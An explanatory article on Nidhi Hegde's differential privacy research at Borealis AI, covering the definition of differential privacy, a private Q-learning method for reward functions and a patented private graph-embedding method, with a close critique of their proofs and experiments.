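# Nidhi Hegde's research at Borealis AI on trustworthy machine learning for banking

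## Hegde's role at Borealis AI and the definition of privacy used there

Nidhi Hegde is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton who studies privacy and fairness in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Before joining the university, Hegde led a research team at Borealis AI, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). The team worked largely on how an organisation that holds sensitive records can train a model on them, and use or release that model, without exposing the people in the records. The technical work is based on differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data.

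### Borealis AI and the Edmonton team

RBC established Borealis AI in 2016, as Research Money's *Borealis AI expands to BC* reported. In January 2017, when the group was still called RBC Research, RBC (2017) announced a lab in Edmonton. Its head academic adviser in machine learning was Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. By February 2018, Borealis AI (2018) had labs in Toronto/Waterloo, Edmonton and Montreal, and described itself as "a curiosity-driven research centre" doing fundamental and applied work. That April, Borealis AI (2018) announced a computer vision lab in Vancouver, due to open in the fall.

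Hegde came to Borealis AI from telecommunications research. Hegde's own page lists the previous job, at Nokia's Bell Labs in France, as running from January 2015 to March 2018. Hegde's staff profile dates the move to the University of Alberta to February 2020. Neither gives a starting month at Borealis AI, so the job there can be dated only to the 23 months in between.

Both biographies describe the team's work in a single sentence, saying that it developed privacy-preserving methods for machine learning models and worked on other applied problems for the bank, which Hegde does not name. The privacy work included a method for hiding the rewards used to train a reinforcement learning system, described in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019). It also included a patented way of learning from networks of linked people or accounts, described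 in *System and method for machine learning architecture with privacy-preserving node embeddings* (Hegde, Sharma and Sapienza, 2023).

Hegde had worked on privacy before joining Borealis AI, at Technicolor's research lab in Paris. In *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines*, Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié (2012) studied whether a service could recommend films to people who did not trust it with their ratings. In their scheme, each user randomly scrambles an answer before sending it. The service can still learn which films are alike, but it may need many more users. With N films, the number of users needed grows roughly as N log N if each user has rated a fixed fraction of the films, and roughly as N²/w if each has rated only a small number w. In *Making fairness and privacy a priority*, an Amii interview given after leaving Borealis, Hegde traced an interest in differential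 privacy to work on a film recommender, presumably this one.

### Why deleting names or encrypting files is not enough

Deleting names from a dataset often fails to protect the people in it, because the remaining details can still single a person out. *Differential Privacy*, a textbook chapter by Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), describes the standard example. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers, but with sex, zip code and date of birth. In an attack that cost $20, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter roll and compared the two files. Six people in Cambridge shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code, which identified Weld's record. A bank's list of dated payments would probably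 be no harder to match.

Encryption stops people without the key from reading the data, but it doesn't limit what the key's owner reveals by publishing a result. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can now work out that the new employee earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000, or $630,000, even if the salary records stay encrypted. A trained model is also a result computed from data, and publishing it can reveal some of that data. Large language models, for instance, have sometimes reproduced passages of their training text word for word.

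The salary leaked because both averages were exact. If the company had added a little random noise to each, nobody could have told whether the change came from the new salary or the noise. Differential privacy turns this idea into a quantitative guarantee.

### The definition

The definition applies to randomised algorithms, which can give different answers when run twice on the same data. It compares an algorithm's behaviour on two *neighbouring inputs*, which differ only in whatever needs protection. For a table of bank customers, the neighbours are usually the table with a given customer and the same table without that customer.

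Wang and Hegde use the standard form. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (epsilon and delta) if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs d and d′ and every set Z of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ Z] + δ

For any outcome, the probability when the customer is in the table and the probability when the customer is not are each at most e^ε times the other, plus δ. The bound holds in both directions because the definition covers every pair in either order.

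Epsilon is the main control on the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values make it stronger. At ε = 0.5 the multiplier e^ε is about 1.65, so an outcome that has a 10% chance without the customer has at most about a 16.5% chance with the customer. Leaving δ aside, an observer who starts out 50% sure that the customer is in the table can end up at most about 62% sure. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, which makes it perfectly private but useless.

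Delta is a margin of error, but even a small δ can allow serious disclosures. An algorithm that publishes each customer's complete record with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0, since any one customer's presence changes the output with probability only δ. Fioretto and colleagues therefore advise setting δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else an attacker knows and however much computing power the attacker has, but others may still learn things about a person. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who takes part in a study that finds smoking causes cancer. The smoker's insurer may then raise the premium. This does not breach differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same finding without the smoker. Hegde later described the aim more plainly in the University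 of Alberta's *Innovator Spotlight* (2023), saying that nobody should be able to infer from a trained model that a certain person was involved in its training.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person's data can change the answer. The *sensitivity* of a computation is the largest change in its output when an input is swapped for a neighbouring one. A count has sensitivity 1, since adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. For the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100, Fioretto and colleagues put the sensitivity at 100/10,000, or 0.01 years. The total that customers owe has no finite sensitivity unless the bank caps how much any one customer can contribute to it.

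The *Gaussian mechanism* computes the true answer and adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. For ε between 0 and 1, this satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the standard deviation σ (sigma) of the noise is at least

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × sensitivity / ε

If the answer is a list of numbers, the mechanism adds separate noise to each, and sensitivity means the straight-line distance between the two lists. The noise is proportional to sensitivity and inversely proportional to ε, so halving ε doubles the noise. It depends only weakly on δ, which appears inside the square root of a logarithm.

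### A count of overdrawn customers

Suppose a bank wants to publish how many of its customers were overdrawn last month. The sensitivity is 1, and the bank chooses ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Then σ = √(2 ln(1.25/0.00001)) / 0.5, which is about 9.7. About 95% of the time, the published figure will be within 19 of the true count.

If the true count is 10,000, the bank will probably publish a number between 9,981 and 10,019. An error of about a fifth of one percent wouldn't matter to readers. If the true count is 10, perhaps because the bank is reporting on one small branch, the same margin of error gives a range from −9 to 29. The published number then has roughly a 15% chance of being negative and a 30% chance of being off by more than 10.

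The noise is the same size in both cases because it depends on how much one customer can change the count, which is one, and not on the number of customers. Raising ε to near 1, the upper end of the formula's range, still leaves σ at about 4.8, which is too much noise for the small branch. This is hard to avoid because a count of 10 is close to being information about particular people.

RBC had 16 million clients in 2018. For a table of that size, the example's δ of 0.00001 is too large, because the reckless algorithm described earlier would expose 160 clients on average. Cutting δ to one in a billion fixes this and raises σ only from 9.7 to 12.9.

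The other choice is the normal distribution itself. For a single count, noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, is more accurate. Fioretto and colleagues show that at ε = 0.5 it gives an average error of 2, with δ equal to zero, whereas the Gaussian noise here gives nearly 8. The Gaussian mechanism is worth using when the output is a long list of numbers, because its noise is scaled to the straight-line distance between outputs, which can be much smaller than the sum of the separate changes used to scale Laplace noise.

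### Repeated use, further computation and sampling

*Composition* is the rule for how privacy loss accumulates when a bank publishes more than one figure about the same customers. In its simplest form, the epsilons add up, and so do the deltas. If the bank publishes its overdraft count every month for a year at ε = 0.5, a customer who appears in all twelve tables has a guarantee of only ε = 6. The multiplier e^ε rises from 1.65 to about 403, which leaves very little protection. Sharper theorems show that over many small releases the total can grow more like the square root of their number, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. This matters a lot in machine learning, where training may use the private data thousands of times.

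*Post-processing*, meaning any computation on an already private output that does not go back to the raw data, leaves the privacy guarantee intact. The bank can therefore round its noisy count to a whole number, or replace a count of −3 with 0. Outsiders can also analyse the published figure however they like, or combine it with a voter roll, without weakening the guarantee.

The last rule, *amplification by sampling*, applies to algorithms that use only a random part of the data. If each customer has a 1% chance of inclusion and nobody outside learns who was included, a computation that is private at ε = 0.5 on the sample is private at about ε = 0.0065 for the full table, because a given customer's record is unused 99% of the time. This helps little with a single count, since the bank must multiply the sampled figure by 100, which multiplies the noise too. It helps more in training, where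 an algorithm typically makes a long series of small updates, each from a small random batch of records.

All of these rules take the choice of neighbouring inputs as given, but making that choice is much of the difficulty. Banerjee and colleagues already faced a version of this problem with film ratings. Two tables of ratings could count as neighbours if they differed in everything one person had rated, or only if they differed in a single rating. The second definition protects far less. Changing the definition also changes the sensitivity, and therefore the noise.

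Wang and Hegde point out that amplification by sampling relies on neighbouring inputs that differ in one data point, whereas two reward functions can differ everywhere at once, so some of the privacy gained by sampling can be lost. A link between two people in a network raises a separate problem, because it belongs to both of them. Both cases raise the question of what counts as a neighbouring input when the secret is not a row in a table.

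## Keeping a reward function private in reinforcement learning

In 2019, Wang and Hegde published a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on keeping a reward function private. A reward function is the rule that scores each action in each situation, and it can contain personal information if a company builds it from people's records. For example, a recommender system may score its suggestions by what users clicked on in the past, so anyone who recovers the scores learns something about the clicks.

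### How a trained program reveals its rewards

At each step, a reinforcement learning program observes a *state* (a description of its current situation), takes an action and receives a reward. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma). At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81.

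*Q-learning* works by estimating a *value function*, written Q(s, a). This is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

The program starts with arbitrary estimates. After each reward, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards the right-hand side, which it computes from that reward and its current estimates. If there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes Q, and each correction slightly changes the network's weights.

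An attacker can rearrange the equation to calculate the reward. Suppose a company releases a value function that gives an action a value of 5, and the action always leads to a state whose best action has a value of 4. With γ = 0.9, the reward for the first action must be 5 − 0.9 × 4, or 1.4. An attacker who knows where each action leads can repeat this for every state and action. If the attacker sees only the program's behaviour, they can try *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. This is less exact, because many reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

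### Why noise at each state is not enough

Wang and Hegde call two reward functions r and r′ neighbouring inputs if they differ by at most 1 at every state and action (‖r − r′‖∞ ≤ 1). Differential privacy then limits how well anyone can tell from the learned value function which of the two the program trained on.

Because such neighbours can differ at every state, noise added state by state has to grow with the number of states. Suppose there are 100 states and the value of an action can shift by 1 in each. The straight-line distance between the two lists of values is √100, or 10, so the Gaussian mechanism needs ten times as much noise as it would for one state. With a million states it needs 1,000 times as much. In the paper a state can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many states and the required noise is infinite. Protecting only the states visited in training doesn't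 help, because anyone with the released function can query it at other states.

Wang and Hegde treat the whole value function as a single data point, using a mechanism that Hall and colleagues published in 2013. This works because the slope of a neural network's output has a limit, L, called the Lipschitz constant, so the output can't jump arbitrarily between nearby states. They therefore measure the distance between two value functions with a norm that depends on the size and slope of the difference between them. That distance stays finite however many states there are, so sensitivity is finite too.

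### The method

For each action, the noise is a separate random curve over all the states, drawn from a *Gaussian process*. The curve's height at any state has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its heights at states x and y have correlation exp(−β|x − y|), a formula called the kernel. With β = 10, for instance, the correlation is about 0.90 for states 0.01 apart and 0.007 for states 0.5 apart. Because neighbouring states get nearly the same noise, an attacker can't average it away by querying many states close together.

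The algorithm computes each curve only at the states it reaches. At each new state, it draws a height that fits those already drawn and inserts it into a list sorted by state. With this kernel, the new height depends only on the heights at the nearest recorded state on each side, so answering N queries takes time proportional to N log N, compared with N² for other kernels.

Training then goes as follows:

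1. The program takes the action with the highest noisy value, meaning Q plus the curve, and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It computes a target from that reward and the noisy values at the next state.
3. After B such steps, it changes the network's weights to reduce the average squared gap between the noisy values and their targets.

A run of T steps therefore has T/B updates. The reset factor J is the number of times the algorithm draws fresh curves during the run. With J = 1 it uses the same curves throughout, and with J = T/B it draws new ones for each update. Wang and Hegde recommend J = T/B because training worked better that way, presumably since fresh noise partly cancels out over many updates.

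### The privacy theorem

Theorem 5 in the paper gives the amount of noise needed. It uses the learning rate α, which sets the size of each update, and a number k, which the user chooses and which limits how high the noise may rise. Let v = 4α(k + 1)/B, and set β = 1/v. The algorithm is then (ε, δ′)-differentially private for neighbouring reward functions, where

δ′ = δ + J × exp(−(2k − 8.68√β σ)²/2)

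provided that 2k > 8.68√β σ and

σ ≥ √(2(T/B) ln(e + ε/δ)) × C/ε, with C = (v² + v)L²

The noise must grow with the square root of the number of updates, so training for 100 times as many updates requires 10 times as much noise, rather than the 100 times that simple composition would require.

The extra term in δ′ covers the chance that a curve rises too high. The noise affects each update, so a very high curve could change Q by more than the proof allows. If 2k exceeds 8.68√β σ by 5, the chance is at most about 4 in a million per curve. With J = 100, the term is then about 0.0004, which is larger than the δ of 0.0001 in the paper's experiments. A gap of 6 reduces the term to about 0.0000015. A larger k widens the gap, but it also increases C and therefore the noise.

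### Problems in the proof

The noise formula in the theorem doesn't match the one in its proof. In the proof, C is the square of the sensitivity, so σ should be proportional to √C, but the theorem makes it proportional to C. When C is below 1, as in the paper's experiments, the theorem's formula gives too little noise. The preprint, *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), lists the experimental settings in an appendix. With those settings and ε = 0.9, the theorem's formula gives σ of about 0.32, while the proof's gives about 3.7.

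The printed settings also fail the condition that 2k must exceed 8.68√β σ. The left side is 46, and the right side is about 131 even with the smaller σ. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment as printed. Using √C and a larger k would probably fix this, but it would also add much more noise. The preprint was last revised on 11 November 2019, and no correction is known to have appeared elsewhere.

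The privacy guarantee also depends on which function the company releases. The proof covers Q with the random curve added, but the last line of the algorithm returns Q without the curve. A company that followed the algorithm literally would therefore publish a function the proof doesn't cover. Some noise does reach the network's weights during training, but the proof doesn't rely on that. The last line may just be a mistake, since Wang and Hegde refer elsewhere in the paper to releasing a noised value function.

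If the company does release the noisy function, post-processing protects anything computed from it alone, including a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained only on the noisy Q. This protection doesn't extend to methods that use the raw rewards again to adjust the policy, which Wang and Hegde note would need noise in the policy as well.

### How much accuracy the noise costs

For continuous states the paper has no guarantee of utility. Wang and Hegde point out that the Bellman equation may then have more than one solution, so even ordinary Q-learning has no guaranteed performance. They instead prove a bound for a finite number of states, n, with J = 1. The expected error in the learned values, averaged over the states, is at most

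2√2 σ / (√(nπ) (1 − γ))

For σ = 0.4, n = 100 and γ = 0.9, this comes to about 0.64. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so an error of 0.64 would be fairly small.

The √n in this bound looks like a mistake, because it implies that the average error shrinks to zero as the number of states grows. The noise at each state has an average size of about 0.8σ, and the average of those sizes stays about the same however many states there are. Dividing the result of the underlying lemma, in the preprint's appendix, by n leaves no √n. Without the √n, the example gives 6.4 instead of 0.64, and 6.4 is more than half of the largest possible value.

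Setting J = 1 also conflicts with the privacy proof, which adds up the privacy losses as if each update had independent noise. That assumption fits J = T/B, but with J = 1 every update shares the same noise curves. The accuracy bound and the privacy proof therefore apply to different versions of the algorithm.

### The experiment

Wang and Hegde tested the algorithm on one small artificial problem with states between 0 and 1 and episodes of 50 steps, averaging the results over 10 random seeds. As σ rose, the algorithm needed more training to reach the same total reward. When it used new curves at every update, it usually ended close to the best result, especially when σ was below 0.4.

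They then compared it with other methods at ε = 0.9 and ε = 0.45. One, from a 2013 paper by Venkitasubramaniam, adds noise directly to the rewards. Another, by Abadi and colleagues, adds noise to the neural network's updates, but loses much of its usual benefit from sampling when whole reward functions differ. At ε = 0.45, neither method improved during training, while Wang and Hegde's algorithm clearly did. A method by Balle and colleagues did about as well as theirs, but it protects the rewards in a fixed set of records rather than the whole reward function.

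This comparison is fair only if all the methods provide the stated privacy. If the algorithm used the theorem's formula, it added about a twelfth of the noise that the proof requires. With the other settings unchanged, the proof's formula gives σ of about 7 at ε = 0.45, far above the levels at which the algorithm did well. The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn with moderate functional noise, but not that it can do so at ε = 0.45.

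### Whether the method hides a person's preferences

In a blog post about the paper, RBC Borealis, as the lab is now called, wrote that the method "blocks individual preferences from being identified". It gave the example of a listener who loves indie music. The system could use the listener's behaviour to improve its recommendations to others, while hiding what it had learned about the listener.

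The theorem gives that result only if one person cannot change the reward by more than 1 at any state or action. That depends on how the company builds the reward function. Suppose the reward for recommending a song is the number of listeners who liked it. Removing one listener then changes each reward by at most 1, so the theorem applies. If the company instead counts every click, a listener who clicked 50 times on a song could change its reward by 50. Getting from one reward function to the other would take 50 neighbouring steps, and a guarantee of ε = 0.45 per step would weaken to ε = 22.5, which is practically no protection. To prevent this, the company would have to cap each person's contribution.

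The rewards must also vary by much more than 1 overall, or the program can't learn anything useful. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, any two reward functions are neighbours, including two that favour opposite actions. At ε = 0.45, a program that is equally accurate in both cases could then choose the right action at most about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A count over thousands of listeners avoids this problem, because the total can be large while each person's share stays small. With a reward function for a single listener, however, scores from 0 to 1 would keep the listener's taste private but prevent the system from learning it. The system could learn the taste from scores that run from 0 to 100, but the theorem's guarantee would then cover only differences of about one point.

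Even with a suitable reward function, the guarantee covers only the rewards. Wang and Hegde acknowledge that the states a program visits can reveal a user's age, gender or occupation, but their method doesn't protect those states. In *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024) also note that protecting the reward function makes sense when it represents someone's private preferences, but doesn't protect the state. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked for a clearer comparison with Balle and colleagues, whose definition of privacy also covers changes in states and actions. One conference reviewer of Wang and Hegde's paper found the motive for protecting rewards unclear and asked for real applications.

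### An attempt to recover the rewards

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested this algorithm and seven other private methods against an attack using inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers trained programs on 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Half the grids were 5 by 5 and half were 10 by 10. The attacker knew the rules of the game and the trained policy, and tried to work out the reward in each square. The researchers ran each method at eight levels of ε and without noise, repeating every test ten times.

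If the noise protected the rewards, the attacker's error should have grown as ε fell. The error showed no clear trend for any of the eight methods. It stayed flat for Wang and Hegde's algorithm, which also collected much less reward than the others. Prakash and colleagues concluded that a private policy does not necessarily keep the reward function private.

The flat line is weak evidence of a leak in Wang and Hegde's algorithm. At ε = 0.1, the noise listed for this type of program had a standard deviation of 94,229, which should have hidden almost everything about the rewards. Yet the attacker did no better without any noise. Most likely the attack recovered little from this type of program with or without noise, though the noise may also have failed to affect the policy as intended.

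The test also differed from the theorem's setting. The grids had a finite number of squares rather than continuous states, and Prakash and colleagues set the noise with a standard software library instead of Theorem 5. They also defined neighbours more narrowly, as reward functions whose straight-line distance from each other is at most 1. Changing the reward by 1 in all 25 squares of a small grid gives a distance of 5, so two functions that Wang and Hegde count as neighbours may not be neighbours under this definition. A test of the theorem would use continuous states and an attacker trying to tell two neighbouring reward functions apart.

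### Private reinforcement learning since 2019

Later research has mostly protected people's data instead of the reward function. *Differentially Private Temporal Difference Learning with Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Optimization* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2022), which Wang co-wrote, is about privately estimating how good a given policy is. Yang-Zhao and Ng studied programs that act on a whole population, such as one that decides whom to quarantine in an epidemic. They add noise to the population statistics before the program receives them. One person has little effect on such statistics, so the accuracy lost to privacy shrinks as the population grows.

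Another common approach protects a person's entire *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards they generate. Two datasets are then neighbours if one contains a trajectory that the other lacks. This is closer to the usual idea of protecting a person than limiting changes in the reward is, and it also protects the states. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rio, Barlier and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to programs that learn from stored data. Its method first trains a private model of how the environment behaves, then trains a policy inside that model without going back to the data.

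*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) extended trajectory privacy to programs that learn while interacting with people. Its method limits how much each person can change the policy and adds noise to the combined update. On two simple control tasks, privacy barely reduced performance until ε fell to about 1. It reduced performance much more on harder tasks. A simulated one-legged robot scored 645 with weak privacy protection, compared with 2,208 without any.

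They also trained a program to give insulin to simulated diabetic patients. At ε of about 38, which is very weak protection, the average score rose from 79 to 110 in one version of the task and fell from 100 to 21 in the other. At ε of about 8, the scores were 17 and −25, respectively. The paper describes this as a limited effect on performance, which is hard to agree with, although the results varied a lot between runs. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews, using a tenth of the relative noise that gave ε of about 38 in the insulin task. The privacy guarantee was therefore probably even weaker.

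Theoretical work has continued on simpler programs. Much of it uses *joint differential privacy*, which requires that one user's data barely affect the actions recommended to everyone else. The data can still be used to personalise that user's own recommendations. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (Lu, Gajane and colleagues, 2026) showed that one established method already meets this definition. The method adds random noise to its value estimates to make the program try new actions, and this noise also provides privacy.

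## Keeping links between people private in graph data

The other privacy method from Hegde's time at Borealis AI hides the links between people in a network. Hegde designed it with Gaurav Sharma and Facundo Sapienza, and RBC filed a provisional US patent application on 10 May 2019. Full applications in the US and Canada followed on 9 May 2020, three months after Hegde moved to the University of Alberta. The US patent was granted on 9 May 2023, with Hegde and colleagues as inventors and RBC as owner.

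### Graphs and node embeddings

A *graph* consists of *nodes* and the links, or edges, between them. In a bank's graph, the nodes might be customers and merchants, and a link might mean that one has paid or lent money to the other. A link can have a weight, such as the amount of a loan. Each node also has *features*, which are numbers that describe it, such as an account balance.

A *node embedding* is a shorter list of numbers that combines a node's features with information about its place in the graph. A *graph convolutional network* computes embeddings in layers. In each layer, it adds up the current embeddings of a node's neighbours, multiplies the sum by a table of learned parameters, and applies a simple nonlinear function f. For all nodes at once, this is

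new H = f(A × H × W)

H contains the embeddings, with one row per node, and W contains the parameters. A is the *adjacency matrix*, a table with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. After one layer, a node's embedding reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours, which are two *hops* away.

The network learns W from nodes with known labels, such as people who have stated their job titles. It can then predict labels for nodes that weren't in the training data, such as new customers. This is called *inductive learning*, and it is the setting of the patent.

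### How predictions can reveal links

A prediction about one node depends on its neighbours, so it can reveal who those neighbours are. Hegde and colleagues describe an attacker who opens fake accounts on a social network, records thousands of friend recommendations and uses them to reconstruct part of the network. In a financial graph, the same kind of inference could reveal whether a loan exists between two parties and how large it is.

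Later research showed that the risk was real. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which appeared a year after the provisional filing, formally defined the attack, in which someone who can query a trained model tries to tell whether two chosen nodes from its training data are linked. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) tested such attacks in the patent's setting. The models' predictions leaked links even to attackers who knew nothing about the graph's structure.

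### The algorithm

Hegde and colleagues call their algorithm Private GraphSAGE, after GraphSAGE, an earlier method for learning from large graphs. Each round of training, or *epoch*, goes as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a small batch of *seed* nodes.
2. It randomly selects a fixed number of each seed's neighbours, then does the same for each of those neighbours, which takes it two hops from the seeds.
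3. It clips the embeddings, shrinking any that are longer than a chosen length C to exactly C.
4. It adds up the clipped embeddings of each node's selected neighbours and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. It does this first for the seeds' neighbours and then for the seeds.
5. It compares its predictions for the seeds with their known labels and works backwards through the layers to correct the parameters. This backward pass also uses the adjacency matrix, so the algorithm adds noise there too.

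With clipping, adding one link changes the sum by at most C, so the sum has finite sensitivity. The parameter corrections need no further noise because the algorithm calculates them from sums and gradients that are already noisy.

Standard graph convolutional networks also scale each link by the number of links its two nodes have. Hegde and colleagues leave this step out because it would make each sum depend on links elsewhere in the graph. They report that omitting it did not reduce accuracy.

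The user can make the algorithm favour well-connected nodes as seeds. The chance of choosing a node is proportional to d^p, where d is the number of links it has (its *degree*) and the user sets p. Suppose the algorithm picks one seed from three nodes with 1, 2 and 7 links. With p = 0, each has a one-third chance. With p = 1, the chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and with p = 2 the third node's chance rises to about 0.91.

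To label a new node after training, the algorithm combines noisy embeddings saved from the last few epochs. It does not reuse the links between existing nodes, so Hegde and colleagues count no extra privacy loss for predictions.

### How the privacy cost adds up

Hegde and colleagues start with the privacy loss from one noisy sum, which the Gaussian mechanism makes (ε, δ)-differentially private. Each sum uses only a few of the graph's links, so amplification by sampling reduces the loss to roughly qε, where q is the probability that the sum uses a given link. They then use composition to add up the losses over all the nodes in a layer, over the layers and over the epochs.

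Sampling helps more in large graphs, where each epoch uses a smaller share of the links. With 10 seeds and up to 5 neighbours for each node, one epoch uses at most 300 links (10 × 5 + 50 × 5). Pubmed, one of the datasets in the patent, has about 40,000 links in its training graph, so an epoch uses less than 1% of them. Cora has only about 2,200 training links, so the share can reach 14%. A large bank's graph would have far more links than either.

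Adding up the privacy loss for every node in a layer is cautious, because a link can affect the sums at no more than two nodes, the ones it connects. Later methods treat all the sums in a layer as a single output. *PriDyG* (2026), which covers graphs that change over time, gives the sensitivity of that output as √2 when every embedding has length 1. Removing a link then changes two sums by 1 each, and √(1² + 1²) = √2.

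### Problems in the privacy accounting

The accounting doesn't cover degree-based sampling. In the formula for q, every node is equally likely to be a seed, which is true only when p = 0. When p is higher, links influence which nodes the algorithm picks. In the example with p = 1, removing a link between the first and third nodes leaves them with 0 and 6 links. The first node's chance of being a seed falls from 0.1 to zero, so anyone who could tell that it had been a seed would know it had a link. No finite ε allows for that without a δ of at least 0.1 for a single draw. The noise may hide which nodes were seeds, but the patent's calculation doesn't establish how well.

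*Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) reports the same difficulty in surveys. The usual amplification theorems assume that the sampling scheme doesn't depend on the private data. When it does, sampling can weaken a privacy guarantee instead of strengthening it.

Setting p = 0 fixes the choice of seeds, but some links remain much more exposed than others. Suppose two nodes have 100 links each, including one to each other, and their other neighbours have at most five links each. With samples of five, the algorithm uses the link between these two hubs about five times as often as a link between two people who have no other contacts, because it can reach the hubs from so many seeds. Hegde and colleagues calculate q by scoring each link by how likely it is to be used, scaling the scores to add up to 1 over the graph, and adding up the scores of the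 sampled links. This amounts to averaging over the sampled links, but a guarantee for every link has to use the largest probability, as *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (2024) explains for surveys in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others.

The noise may also be too small. If a node has more neighbours than the algorithm selects, removing one link lets another neighbour take its place in the sum. The sum can then change by 2C rather than C, which requires twice the noise. The noise may also be too small for weighted links, which the patent's claims cover, because the calculation assumes that every link counts as 1. If a bank used loan amounts as weights, one large loan could change a sum by far more than C, so the bank would have to cap or rescale the amounts first.

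### The experiments

Hegde and colleagues tested the method on Cora and Pubmed, two networks of academic papers linked by citations, by predicting each paper's topic. They also tested it on a set of protein-interaction graphs, by predicting what each protein does. They acknowledge that links between proteins raise no obvious privacy concern, and used these graphs as a stand-in for a large graph of a different kind. None of the data came from a bank. They chose seeds uniformly (p = 0) in all the tests, so they did not test degree-based sampling.

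| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Epochs | δ | F1 without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.77 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 300 | 0.0001 | 0.83 |
| Protein interactions | 56,944 | 818,716 | 60 | 0.00001 | 0.74 |

The *F1 score* measures prediction accuracy, counting both false alarms and missed cases, with a perfect score of 1. For the citation networks, Hegde and colleagues held out 1,000 papers and their links, trained on the rest, and predicted the topics of the held-out papers. For the proteins, they trained on 20 graphs and predicted on two new ones. The protein predictions were easier to make privately because no links connected the new graphs to the old ones, so the model needed only its trained parameters.

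They plotted F1 against ε as they varied the noise. On Pubmed, they also varied the number of epochs from 30 to 400. More epochs can improve accuracy but use up more of the privacy budget. They concluded that the loss of accuracy was small enough for practical use, but the text gives F1 scores only for the models without privacy, and the private results appear only as curves. It also lists settings and a non-private score of 0.84 for a fourth dataset, from the discussion site Reddit, but no private result. With 11.6 million links, Reddit would have been the closest of the four to a bank's network in size.

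The values of δ are too large for the number of links in each dataset, because they would allow an algorithm to publish about five links outright in Cora, four in Pubmed and eight in the protein data.

Some of the tests also used very little noise, with σ ranging from 0.1 to 1 on Cora. A single noisy sum has ε of about 3 at σ = 1, but about 80 at σ = 0.1. Sampling multiplies ε by q only when ε is small. Under Bun and colleagues' formula for random sampling, a 1% sample reduces an ε of 3 to about 0.2, but an ε of 80 only to about 75, whereas multiplying 80 by q would give 0.8. If the patent's curves use that multiplication throughout, they greatly overstate the privacy at low noise.

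At the other extreme, σ reached 100 on the protein data, where the algorithm selected up to 30 neighbours. The noise added to each entry of the sum then had a standard deviation of 100C, while the sum before noise had a length of at most 30C.

Hegde and colleagues do not describe comparing their private graph model with one that ignores the links, which would have been a useful test. A model that ignores the links protects them perfectly, so a private graph model is worth using only if it is more accurate. In *Node-Level Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks* (Daigavane, Madan and colleagues, 2021), a private graph model beat models without links on all four datasets in the main comparison, although at ε of up to 12.

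### Protecting a link and protecting a person

Hegde and colleagues aim for *edge privacy*, in which two graphs are neighbouring inputs if they differ in one link. A person usually has many links, and the guarantee is weaker for all of them together than for any one. At ε = 0.5 per link, it weakens to ε = 10 for the full set of a customer's 20 links. A link can also be inferred from other links, since two people with many contacts in common probably know each other. *EdgeRefine* (2026), a more recent edge-privacy method, also treats links as interdependent.

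Edge privacy doesn't cover features or labels. In one of the patent's examples, the graph's nodes carry account balances, and the method adds no noise to protect the balances themselves. A new customer's own links are also exposed, because the algorithm uses them without noise to decide which saved embeddings to combine. This matters if someone else sees the prediction about a genuine customer, but not if an attacker created the account and already knows its links.

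*Node privacy* protects a person's features, label and links. Two graphs are neighbouring inputs if one contains a node, with all its links, that the other lacks. Node privacy is much harder to achieve because one person can affect the embeddings of many others. Daigavane and colleagues limit how many training examples can include any one person. With a limit of 10 links per person and a two-layer network, each person can still appear in 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 examples. They also had to prove a new amplification theorem, because the standard one assumes that each training example depends on only one person.

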